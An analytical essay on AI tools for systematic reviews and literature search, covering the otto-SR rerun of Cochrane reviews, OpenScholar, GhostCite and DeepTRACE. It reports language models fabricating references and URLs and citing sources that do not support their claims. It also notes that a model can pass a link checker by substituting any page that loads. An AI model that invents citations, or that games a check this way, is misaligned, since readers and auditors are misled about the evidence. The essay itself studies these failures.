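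Such detail seems to be unusual. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in NICE Clinical Guidelines* (2026) found that NICE evidence reviews reported AI use inconsistently and often left out validation, performance and limitations. *Infrequent and Limited to Literature Reviews*, which covers cancer drugs, found that companies disclosed AI use in five submissions to NICE, all for literature reviews. The companies generally named the tool or method but explained little about how they had applied it. The outside experts who assess submissions for NICE nevertheless described the methods as robust and appropriate.

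## otto-SR: an automated rerun of twelve Cochrane reviews

In 2025 a team led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, used language models to rerun and update a whole issue of twelve Cochrane reviews. Their system, otto-SR, follows the steps of a systematic review but uses language models for three of them: screening, data extraction and judging risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint by Cao, Arora and colleagues that has been revised since June 2025, reports separate tests of each of the three steps, then the rerun.

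The user first uploads the citations from a database search. According to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a web page that summarises the first version, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the article PDFs into structured text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then screens the abstracts and full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini extracts the data.

otto-SR produces a screening decision for each record, then an extracted value for each data item and a risk-of-bias judgement for each study. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the decisions come with reasoning linked to the source. The link is the useful part because a reader can check whether the passage supports the decision, even if the model's stated reasoning isn't what produced that decision. The search happens outside the system, so an auditor has to get the search strings from whoever ran them.

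### Why automate one step at a time

The usual argument for automation is speed, but another is that people make mistakes. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, say that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors. Most are minor, such as rounding mistakes, but some are more serious. Screeners also reject studies they should keep, and fatigue probably makes this worse when a search returns tens of thousands of records.

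If a system keeps the steps of a review, people can compare its output at each step with that of human reviewers and correct one step before the next begins. For example, if a trial is missing from the final analysis, an auditor can use otto-SR's records to find out whether it was absent from the uploaded citations, rejected on its abstract or rejected on its full text. The auditor usually can't determine this with a free-form research agent that skips these steps.

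Errors can carry over from one step to the next even when the steps are separate. For example, a study wrongly excluded at screening never reaches extraction. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a review of 47 studies which found that abstract screening tools had matured but extraction tools had not. They also cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, but they often stopped using tools, mainly because they didn't know how well the tools performed.

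### Screening

Sensitivity is the share of eligible records that a screener keeps, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener rejects, TN / (TN + FP). Neither figure is very informative alone, because a screener could reach perfect sensitivity by keeping every record or perfect specificity by rejecting every record.

Cao and colleagues measured sensitivity and specificity on 32,357 records from five reviews. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, and pairs of graduate-level researchers had 81.7% and 98.1%. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about three of every 100 eligible studies, and a human pair would miss about 18. The difference in specificity is small. Over the whole set, otto-SR would wrongly keep roughly 680 records and the humans roughly 615.

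The human pairs missed a surprisingly high 18% of eligible studies, compared with the 13% that Cochrane's joint rules give for one person screening abstracts alone. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the pairs also screened full texts, but a second screener is supposed to reduce misses. The pairs may have missed more because they were applying eligibility criteria that other people had written. The test is good evidence that otto-SR screens better than those pairs, but weaker evidence that it would beat an experienced Cochrane team working on its own review.

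The reliability of these percentages also depends on how many eligible studies the five reviews contained. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues tested GPT-5 alongside two human screeners in orthopaedics. The model did well, but each topic had so few eligible studies that the intervals were wide.

### Data extraction

The extraction test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews. otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the human researchers 79.7%. The humans' error rate of about 20% is somewhat higher than the 15% that Tahmasebi and colleagues report for published reviews, so here too the comparison may slightly overstate the system's advantage.

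An accuracy of 93.1% is less reassuring when a result depends on several numbers. A trial with a yes-or-no outcome usually enters a meta-analysis as four counts. If errors were independent, otto-SR would get all four right for 75% of trials, and the human researchers for 40%. For a pool of nine trials, like the one behind the main e-cigarette result, otto-SR would get all 36 counts right only about 8% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because real errors tend to cluster in badly reported trials, and many errors would barely change the pooled result. Still, the risk of error is a good reason for the ARISMA rule that a person should confirm every figure that enters a pooled result.

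Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, came to a similar view after testing a different, open-source system. Its accuracy on one outside dataset was 84.4%, which rose to 96.3% after they adjusted the extraction method without changing the prompting technique. They concluded that the system could help a human reviewer extract text but couldn't yet replace people for extracting numbers.

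### Risk of bias

The later version of the preprint adds a test of risk-of-bias judgements on 345 studies from 12 reviews. It reports agreement as Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. otto-SR scored 0.98 with RoB 2 (the Cochrane tool for randomised trials), 0.95 with the Newcastle-Ottawa scale (for non-randomised studies) and 0.74 with QUADAS-2 (for studies of diagnostic tests).

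These scores look far better than a result for a general chatbot. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* tested ChatGPT-o3 with RoB 2, found a balanced accuracy of 0.57, and concluded that the model wasn't ready to work alone. But the two measures can give very different scores to the same set of judgements. Suppose that 90 of 100 trials are at low risk of bias and 10 at high risk, and that a model rates all 100 as low. With two categories, Gwet's coefficient is

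AC = (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = 2π(1 − π)

Here *A* is the observed agreement, 0.90, and π is the average share of "low" ratings given by the model and the reference, 0.95. *E* is therefore 0.095 and the coefficient is 0.89, even though the model missed every high-risk trial. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct ratings within each category, is only 0.50.

otto-SR did not necessarily rate everything as low risk. A score of 0.98 requires almost complete agreement, and the system may be better than a chatbot with a general prompt. To find out, an auditor needs a table comparing otto-SR's ratings with the reference ratings. The table would show whether otto-SR missed any high-risk trials, which is the error most likely to make weak evidence look strong.

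### The rerun of twelve reviews

otto-SR processed 146,276 records from the twelve Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. If its sensitivity was again 96.7%, it missed about four of roughly 118 eligible studies. At a specificity of 97.9%, it would also have kept about 3,070 irrelevant records, or about 27 for every eligible study it found.

| | Expected from the test rates | Reported for the rerun |
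|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies missed | About 4 in total | Median of 0 per review, interquartile range 0 to 0.25 |
| Irrelevant records kept | About 3,070 | No figure in the abstract |

The median number of wrongly excluded studies per review was zero, but the interquartile range shows that otto-SR wrongly excluded some. With twelve whole numbers, the most common way of calculating quartiles gives an upper quartile of 0.25 only if the nine lowest are zero and the tenth is one. The two highest must then be at least one each, so otto-SR wrongly excluded at least three studies in total, which is close to the expected four.

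These are only the detectable misses. If the original authors and otto-SR both rejected an eligible study, no disagreement prompted a second look. If otto-SR missed 3.3% of the eligible studies that the original authors did not include, that would add about two misses. The number could be higher if people and models struggle with the same vague abstracts.

otto-SR (2025), a companion web page of unclear authorship, gives different totals. It has the system finding all 64 of the original studies and 54 more, which makes 118 rather than 114 and leaves no room for a wrongly excluded original study. Perhaps there were 118 eligible studies in total and the system found 114 of them by itself. That would fit the other figures, but it is a guess, and only a list of the studies would settle it.

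The original Cochrane teams may not have overlooked all 50 extra studies. They found 64 of the 118 studies, but would have found about 96 if they had matched the human pairs in the screening test. They may have done worse than those pairs, or otto-SR may have applied the eligibility criteria more broadly. The rerun was also an update, so some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. The original reviewers should be judged only on studies they could have found.

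### Three changes in statistical significance

In the new meta-analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. A risk ratio is conventionally significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes 1, the value for no effect. Adding studies can make a result significant without changing the estimate. For example, a risk ratio of 0.85 with an interval from 0.71 to 1.02 isn't significant, but if new studies double the amount of information and leave the ratio unchanged, the interval narrows to 0.75 to 0.97, which excludes 1. A result can stop being significant when new studies pull the estimate towards 1 or disagree enough to widen the interval. Corrected data from the old studies can shift a result either way.

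Three changes in twelve reviews is a lot compared with the replications by Hamilton and colleagues, where none of the ten meta-analyses changed in this way once the team had resolved the discrepancies. The two samples are too small for a firm comparison, but Hamilton and colleagues kept the original selection of studies, while otto-SR selected studies afresh and brought the reviews up to date. The choice of studies may therefore affect a conclusion more than small extraction errors. It is unclear whether any of the three changes would alter treatment, because a doctor might give the same advice after an interval moves from just above 1 to just below it.

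In the later version, two people reviewed all discrepancies, and the meta-analyses used the screening and extraction outputs that had been through this review. The three changes therefore came from otto-SR and its human checkers together. If both checkers reviewed every record that otto-SR kept and the original authors hadn't, each would have read an estimated 3,070 irrelevant records. At five minutes a record, that would take each of them more than 250 hours.

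### How the claims changed between versions

The first version of the preprint gave a different impression of how independently the system worked. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Cao with the same title as the preprint, combined the newer study counts with much of the older language.

| | First version, June 2025 | Conference abstract, May 2026 | Later version of the preprint |
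|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "End-to-end", from search to analysis | Screening and extraction | Screening, extraction and risk of bias |
| Extra studies | Median of 2 per review, "likely missed" by the original authors | 114 found, against 64 | 114 found, against 64 |
| Time | Two days, for about 12 work-years | Same | "Rapidly" |
| Human review in the rerun | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Two people checked all discrepancies |
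| Performance | "Superhuman" | "Superhuman" | "High" |

*Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) points out that the figure of 12 work-years assumes one year per review. That year includes planning, searching, analysis and writing, most of which otto-SR leaves to people. Justin Clark of Bond University made the same complaint to *Nature*, saying his excitement faded when he saw that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (extract reposted by the librarian Gary Price, 2025). The later version answers part of this by adding risk-of-bias assessment and describing the system as automating three tasks.

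Anyone who quotes otto-SR therefore has to check which version a claim comes from. A reader of the conference abstract could reasonably conclude that otto-SR changed the significance of three Cochrane results by itself in two days. It is also easy to attribute the headline percentages to the wrong test. *meta-pipe* (2026), a paper about another automated review system, credits otto-SR with reproducing 12 Cochrane reviews "with 96.7% screening sensitivity and 93.1% extraction accuracy", but those rates come from separate tests on five and seven reviews.

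### Objections to the evaluation

The screening test scores otto-SR against the original reviewers' decisions, so if those reviewers missed an eligible study, the system would be marked wrong for keeping it and right for rejecting it. The sensitivity of 96.7% therefore measures agreement with the original reviewers about the studies they included, and the rerun itself suggests that such lists can be incomplete. For extraction and risk of bias, Cao and colleagues addressed this problem by having adjudicators review the original judgements blind to build a corrected standard. But *meta-pipe* describes the evaluation as relying on a language model as judge. A model can reliably confirm that two numbers are equal, but it is more likely to err when deciding whether two descriptions of a treatment match.

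The models' training data may also have included the published reviews, with their lists of included studies and risk-of-bias ratings. This can't easily explain the extra studies, since a model reproducing a review from training would give the original list, but it could have raised otto-SR's scores in the other tests. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* shows how hard this is to rule out with a closed model. Gemini 3 returns an error when it detects that it is repeating training text, and no such errors appeared in that study, but GPT-5-mini has no equivalent signal. An auditor would probably have the same problem with otto-SR's screening and extraction models, which also come from OpenAI.

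otto-SR's developers also ran its evaluation. That is common in this field, and Cochrane gives it as a reason for running CESAR, which tests several tools against the same human comparison and can add new ones as results come in. Its use of reviews that are still under way also avoids the problem of training exposure.

However, CESAR hasn't started with otto-SR. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane chose those two tools from 48 submissions and put five more on a reserve list. Cochrane says its advisers had dropped two other finalists because neither had any public evaluation. Gerald Gartlehner, who leads CESAR, presented slides in April 2026 in which otto-SR scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with the RAISE recommendations. That score measures how responsibly the developers built and documented the tool,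 not how accurate it is on new reviews.

No independent team appears to have published a test of otto-SR. The librarian who wrote the UBC Wiki page spoke to the developers in July 2025 but couldn't assess the system without access to it. The developers offered to share a trial version once one was available, but the page still lists the tool as unreleased in 2026.

### What an outside auditor can inspect

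Cochrane's *Data and tools* offers downloads of the data behind the original reviews: the studies and their references, the results for each study, the rows of each analysis, and the risk-of-bias judgements with the reasons for them. If an auditor also has the list of studies in otto-SR's version of a review and the numbers it used from each, she can compare the two versions, look up every added study and redo the meta-analysis. The three reviews whose results changed in statistical significance are the obvious place to begin.

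Checking the exclusions is much harder. She would need otto-SR's decision on every record, and because the tool isn't public, she can get those decisions only if the team releases them. Even with the complete log, a random sample would be a poor way to find missed studies. If there were four eligible studies among about 143,000 rejected records, she would have to read roughly 75,000 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It would be more practical to concentrate on records that otto-SR rejected only after reading the full text.

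She would also need a record of what the human checkers changed, because the same 114 studies could result whether they overturned 20 decisions or 3,000. If they overturned 20, the system was nearly ready to work alone, but if they overturned 3,000, people did much of the final selection.

An auditor cannot inspect the models themselves, because Google and OpenAI hold the weights, and the companies can withdraw the versions that otto-SR used. *AgentSLR*, a pipeline for reviews in epidemiology, is easier to inspect because its developers have published the code for every step from retrieval to the final report. She can read that code and run it on a review she chooses, though she still could not inspect any commercial model it calls.

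## OpenScholar and the problem of invented references

otto-SR can't add a nonexistent study to a review, because it only judges records that someone has uploaded. Most people who ask a language model for a literature summary upload nothing, and a model without a search tool then has to write the references from memory. Some of them will be fabricated, and fabricated references have already reached two US health policy documents. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that including one can be provable misconduct under US federal rules when a paper's citations serve as its data, as they do in a systematic review.

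### Why a model writes references to papers that don't exist

How much a language model retains about a paper depends largely on how often that paper appeared in its training data. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GhostCite* that references are easy to imitate because they follow a rigid format. A model can combine a surname common in the field with a plausible title, a well-known journal and a recent year, and the result looks right even if no such paper exists.

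When a language model writes a reference to a famous paper, the most likely wording is usually also correct. Xu and colleagues gave models the same request several times and found that they repeated real references far more often than fabricated ones. About half of GPT-5's real references repeated a title it had already given, compared with 4% of its fabricated ones. The models also did much worse on recent work, fabricating 28% of the references they dated to 2000 but 99% of those they dated to 2025. This is a serious problem for anyone assessing a new risk, because most of the evidence will be recent.

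With retrieval, the model receives numbered passages from real documents and only has to write the number of the passage it is using. Ordinary software can then turn that number into a full reference by copying the stored record, so the model doesn't have to generate the title. The model can still cite the wrong passage, or ignore the passages and generate an author's name and year without them.

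### How OpenScholar works

OpenScholar is a retrieval-augmented tool for answering scientific questions, built mainly by the University of Washington and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle). *Nature* published the paper in February 2026, but the system dates from 2024. The lead author, Asai (2024), described it that November in a post titled *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*.

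The system draws on a store of 45 million open-access papers, none later than October 2024. The team split these into roughly 240 million passages and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. When a user asks a question, a retriever converts it in the same way and collects the nearest passages. This search is fast but crude, so a second model, the reranker, then ranks these passages by their relevance to the question.

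A language model then drafts an answer with citations from the top passages. The team trained a small model for this, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but the pipeline also works with others, including GPT-4o. In the next step, called self-feedback, the model criticises its own draft in plain language, for instance because a claim has no source, and the system retrieves more papers to fill the gap before the model revises. The cycle continues until the answer reaches set thresholds for factuality and citation accuracy, according to Turner's *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* (2026). The citation check is part of the writing process, so an auditor shouldn't count it as an independent check.

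Asai says that the small model stays grounded in real papers "by construction", but also reports in the same post that it sometimes cites a paper from memory without retrieving it, and that paper may not exist. The public demo shows these citations without a link, so readers can tell which ones to check. Asai also reports that the system may cite a paper that merely mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it, and that it can't use paywalled papers. If the only large trial of a drug is behind a paywall, OpenScholar will leave it out, even if all the citations it does give are accurate.

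OpenScholar appeals to an auditor mainly because the team released the code, the models, the search index and the store of papers. She can repeat a search on exactly the same documents, which nobody can do with the live web. Later versions give up some of these advantages. *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* (2025) describes a successor, Ai2 Scholar QA, whose code is also public. But its index receives new articles continually, and its production version ran on Claude 3.7, a commercial model. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), that work became the report-writing part of a product called Asta. Ai2 has since built DR Tulu, which searches in several steps.

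### The ScholarQABench test

The team tested OpenScholar on its own benchmark, ScholarQABench. The benchmark's four new datasets contain 2,967 questions that need more than one paper to answer: 1,451 in biomedicine, 1,308 in neuroscience, 100 in computer science and 108 across several fields. Experts wrote marking criteria for the computer science questions and full answers for the 108 questions across several fields, spending about an hour on each answer. The team used these criteria and answers to judge the content of the systems' answers, so that part of the test covers only 7% of the questions.

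For citations, the team used a score called citation F1. It combines recall (*R*), the share of statements that their citations fully support, with precision (*P*), the share of citations that actually help to support the statement:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On the computer science questions, GPT-4o without retrieval scored 0.1 out of 100 for its citations. With OpenScholar's pipeline, the same model scored 39.5. A system would get roughly that score if its citations fully supported half of its statements and only a third of the citations were useful. Retrieval therefore removed most of the fabricated references but left many that don't support the sentences they're attached to.

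The gains in correctness were smaller. OpenScholar's 8-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2, another literature tool, by 5.5%, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Computer science* (2026). According to the release, the team doesn't think such systems can fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with the human ones. The University of Washington reports that they preferred the small model's answer 51% of the time, and GPT-4o's 32% of the time without the pipeline and 70% with it. The gain is good evidence for the pipeline, because the underlying model was the same. The preferences are weaker evidence that the answers were better than a person's. The human answers averaged 424 words and those of the two OpenScholar versions 706 and 1,447, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms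 PhDs on literature reviews’*. The paper attributes the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth, which an expert with more than an hour might also have supplied.

The best-known finding from this work is that GPT-4o fabricated 78 to 90% of its citations. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it was answering specialised questions without any search. Asai's earlier post gave 80 to 95% for "inaccurate or nonexistent" citations from GPT-4o and other models, so the figure also changed before publication. Turner notes that hardly anyone still uses GPT-4o, and found far fewer fabricated references with the leading models of spring 2026, though that is one person's experience.

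A model's age doesn't fully explain its fabrication rate, however. An earlier study found a rate of 18% for GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4o and also had no search. The most likely reason for the difference is that its questions were easier or closer to well-known work. A fabrication rate depends on both the model and the questions, so we can't assume the 78 to 90% applies to another topic, let alone another model.

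### Thirteen models in GhostCite

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test of 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They asked each for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science, which produced 331,809 usable references. About half were fabricated. DeepSeek's model had the lowest fabrication rate at 14%, followed by GLM-4.5 at 21% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 22%. The rate was 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

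The prompt probably pushed these rates up. It required an exact number of references and prohibited explanations and apologies, so a model that was asked for ten references on a topic but could produce only six real ones had to invent four or break the instructions. Xu and colleagues describe the rates as a controlled baseline and don't offer them as an estimate for ordinary use.

It is also unclear whether any of the models searched the web. In half of the test, Xu and colleagues turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning through a third-party service, but they warn that this may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. The average rate rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. If the models had been reading search results, the rate should have fallen sharply, as it did when OpenScholar's team gave GPT-4o retrieved papers. It is safest to read all of the GhostCite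 rates as rates for models working from memory.

Two medical comparisons are closer to how people use these products. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology test, found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh item in a list and nine of them on one broad, emerging topic. This fits the GhostCite pattern, since a model runs out of well-known papers sooner on a new topic. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chat tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a medical product, returned some fabricated citations. Access to search doesn't fully explain which tools failed, because Perplexity, which searches the web by default, was among them. By contrast, a 2026 test built around 102 articles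 found no invented articles in its scored searches.

### Dead links and invented links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, studied only systems that could search. They checked web addresses, whereas Xu and colleagues had checked titles. Their program requested each address a system cited and, if the page didn't load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy shows that the page once existed and has since disappeared, which also happens to pages that human authors link to. Rao and colleagues counted an address as invented if it didn't load and had no archived copy from any date.

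| System (all with search) | Links | Failed to load | Dead but archived | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
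| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Ranking the systems only by the share of their links that fail to load would be misleading. OpenAI's deep research agent has the second-highest failure rate, but about two thirds of its failed links point to pages that used to exist. For the four smaller OpenAI systems, the archive had never saved any of the failed links, which suggests that the models generated some addresses instead of taking them from search results.

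Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the URLs they cited, against 4.8% for simpler search tools, but the difference mostly reflects Google's agent. They tested only two agents, and Google's supplied nearly three quarters of the URLs. It cited 113 per report, of which around 15 were invented. OpenAI's agent invented URLs at a lower rate than six of the eight simpler tools.

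An invented address doesn't always mean a fabricated reference, because a model can name a real paper and get its address wrong. These rates also aren't quite the "lower bounds" that Rao and colleagues call them, because a real page that disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it counts as invented. Some invented addresses, on the other hand, aren't counted, because some websites show a generic page for any address, which makes an invented one look live. The abstract gives 53,090 links for these ten systems, but the counts in the table add up to 23,269. Perhaps the larger number includes duplicates or systems that the team later excluded.

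In a second test, three models with search answered 2,177 expert questions, and the share of links that failed to load varied widely by field. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The team then gave the models a link-checking program, urlhealth, and let them correct their answers to 435 of the questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

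Those final figures leave out the 10 to 20% of links that the program couldn't classify, often because a site blocked it or had a paywall. A check of 600 of these links with a real browser found that 11% were dead, so including them would raise the figures by one or two percentage points. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged. Even when the correction works, a model can pass the check by replacing a broken link with any page that loads, whether or not the page supports the claim.

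### How an existence check works, and how it fails

To check thoroughly that a reference exists, a program splits it into its title, authors, year and identifier, which is usually a DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article. The program looks up the DOI, or searches bibliographic databases for the title if there is no DOI, and compares these details with the record it finds. A working DOI isn't enough, because a model can attach a real DOI to a title that doesn't exist.

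Titles rarely match character for character, so the program needs a similarity threshold. Xu and colleagues' CiteVerifier searches several databases and then the web, and compares only titles. It uses the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. A common way to convert this into a similarity score is 1 − *d*/*L*, where *L* is the length of the longer title. CiteVerifier accepts a match if the score is above 0.9.

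Suppose a model cites a Cochrane review as "Electronic cigarettes for smoking reduction", when the real title ends in "cessation". Both titles have 43 characters and differ in four, so the similarity is 1 − 4/43 = 0.907 and the made-up title passes. Checking the authors, year and DOI won't help if the model copied those correctly. A reader would then believe that Cochrane had studied whether e-cigarettes help people smoke less, rather than quit.

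Checks also commonly flag references to real papers. Sixteen papers in the GhostCite sample cite a real machine learning paper, AugMix, under a wrong title, apparently because a conference website's citation button supplies it, and a title check flags all sixteen. In the cardiology test, real articles also came with small mistakes in their titles, DOIs or authors' names. A strict rule about years would reject some correct references, since a paper like OpenScholar's can circulate in 2024 and appear in a journal in 2026. But a loose rule can't distinguish the two 2025 versions of the e-cigarette review, which share a title but report different numbers.

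Databases can also list articles that don't exist. Xu and colleagues found a Google Scholar record for one supposed article, apparently created because other papers had cited it. They couldn't find the article itself, and its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal.

CiteVerifier's flags are more reliable when more of the references it checks are fabricated. In the models' output, where about half the references were fabricated, 98% of the flags the team sampled were right. When the team ran the tool on 2.2 million references in 56,381 published computer science papers, it flagged 2,530, and sixteen people spent about a month checking them. Only 739 (29%) were invalid, including 603 that nobody could trace. Most of the rest were real papers that the search had failed to match.

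The team also checked 400 references that the tool had accepted and found no errors. With a sample that small, up to 0.75% of the accepted references could still be invalid. That would be about 16,000 references, many times the number the tool caught. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some invalid references are ordinary human mistakes, since the rate was already close to 0.9% before ChatGPT existed.

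Language models did badly at checking references. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search switched on through the same third-party service. On average, the models classified 38% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A score so far below chance suggests that the references were misleading, for example because some invalid ones resembled famous papers and some valid ones were obscure. Auditors most need help with references like these, and they will get a more dependable answer by opening the DOI record and comparing the details themselves.

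## Deep research agents: real sources that do not support the claim

A DOI record can confirm that a source exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Checking for that support is important with deep research agents, because they read live web pages and so have less need to invent references. A reader who follows one of their links usually finds a real page about the right drug or law, and has little reason to read on.

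One cause of unsupported citations is the way agents search. Search tools rank pages by how closely they match a query's topic, so a page that contradicts a claim can rank as high as one that supports it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared scientific claims with passages that people had labelled as supporting or refuting them, and found that both kinds of passage shared about as much vocabulary with the claims.

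Details also disappear during a long run. An agent collects more text than its model can handle at once, so it condenses pages into notes, and sometimes condenses the notes again before another model writes the report. "Men under 30 after the second dose" can become "young people" while the citation stays attached. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone.

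A model normally writes a sentence before the citation at its end, so the sentence may already claim more than any source does. Some systems look for sources only after the text is finished, and may then cite the closest match even if nothing they found supports the sentence.

### How DeepTRACE scores an answer

In *DeepTRACE*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how often public AI products cite real sources that do not support their claims. They entered 303 questions through the chatbots' ordinary web pages. Of these, 168 were leading questions on debated topics and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

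A language model splits each answer into statements and marks any filler. Software then records which listed sources each statement cites and downloads the text of each source. Finally, a judge model compares every statement with every source, including sources the statement doesn't cite.

This produces two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the first, *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*. In the second, *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. All other cells are 0. The two main citation measures are

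citation accuracy = Σ*C*ᵢⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ / Σ*C*ᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ*C*ᵢⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ / Σ*F*ᵢⱼ

In this invented example, someone asks "Why should doctors recommend e-cigarettes to smokers?" and gets an answer with five statements and four sources: a systematic review (A), a survey (B), a news article (C) and a trial report (D).

| Statement | Cites | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More smokers quit with e-cigarettes than with patches | A | A, D |
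| 2. Serious harms were rare in the trials | B | A |
| 3. The benefit lasts at least six months | A, C | A, D |
| 4. Most people in the trial vaped daily | none | D |
| 5. Switching halves the risk of lung cancer | C | none |

- Citation accuracy is 2/5, because the answer has five citations and only the two to A are right.
- Citation thoroughness is 2/6, because the sources support the statements in six places and the answer cites two of them.
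- The share of unsupported statements is 1/5 (statement 5).
- The share of uncited sources is 1/4 (source D). The formula printed in the paper gives the cited share instead, but its worked example is correct.
- Source necessity is 2/4, because A and D together support everything that any source supports.
- All five statements are relevant, so that share is 5/5.
- The answer is one-sided, because every statement favours e-cigarettes. It would also be overconfident if the judge gave its tone the highest of five confidence grades.

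Statements 2 and 5 each have one wrong citation and lower the accuracy score equally. But statement 2 is true and only needs a different link, while statement 5 has no support and could change a doctor's advice. An auditor therefore needs the grids as well as the score.

### Results by system, August 2025

Venkit and colleagues collected these results as of 27 August 2025. All figures are percentages.

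| System | One-sided | Relevant statements | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | | | | | |
| You.com | 51.6 | 75.5 | 30.8 | 68.3 | 24.4 |
| Bing | 48.7 | 79.3 | 23.1 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity | 83.4 | 82.0 | 31.6 | 49.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4 | 85.4 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| **Deep research** | | | | | |
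| GPT-5 | 54.67 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com | 63.1 | 45.5 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| You.com ARI | 0.0 | 37.15 | 62.85 | 39.33 | 96.77 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 13.2 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 22.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 12.4 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 40 to 80% for citation accuracy. Most of the table fits that range, but ARI falls just below it and GPT-5 with ordinary search falls well below it. Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text.

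The figures for unsupported statements look unreliable. For three systems (GPT-5 in both modes and ARI), the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. There is no reason they should, because the first is a share of all statements and the second is a share of the relevant ones. Perhaps the calculation counted irrelevant statements as unsupported.

Perplexity's deep research figures are also hard to reconcile. It gave about 30 statements per answer and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per answer, of which three or four were accurate. But if 97.5% of the roughly seven relevant statements per answer had no support, only about one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Citation accuracy is probably the safer measure, because it doesn't depend on which statements the judge treated as filler.

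### One-sided answers to debated questions

The debate questions invite one-sided answers. One asks, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a person might also give reasons only for that side. But the test is easy to pass, because one opposing statement is enough. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions had no statement on one of the sides.

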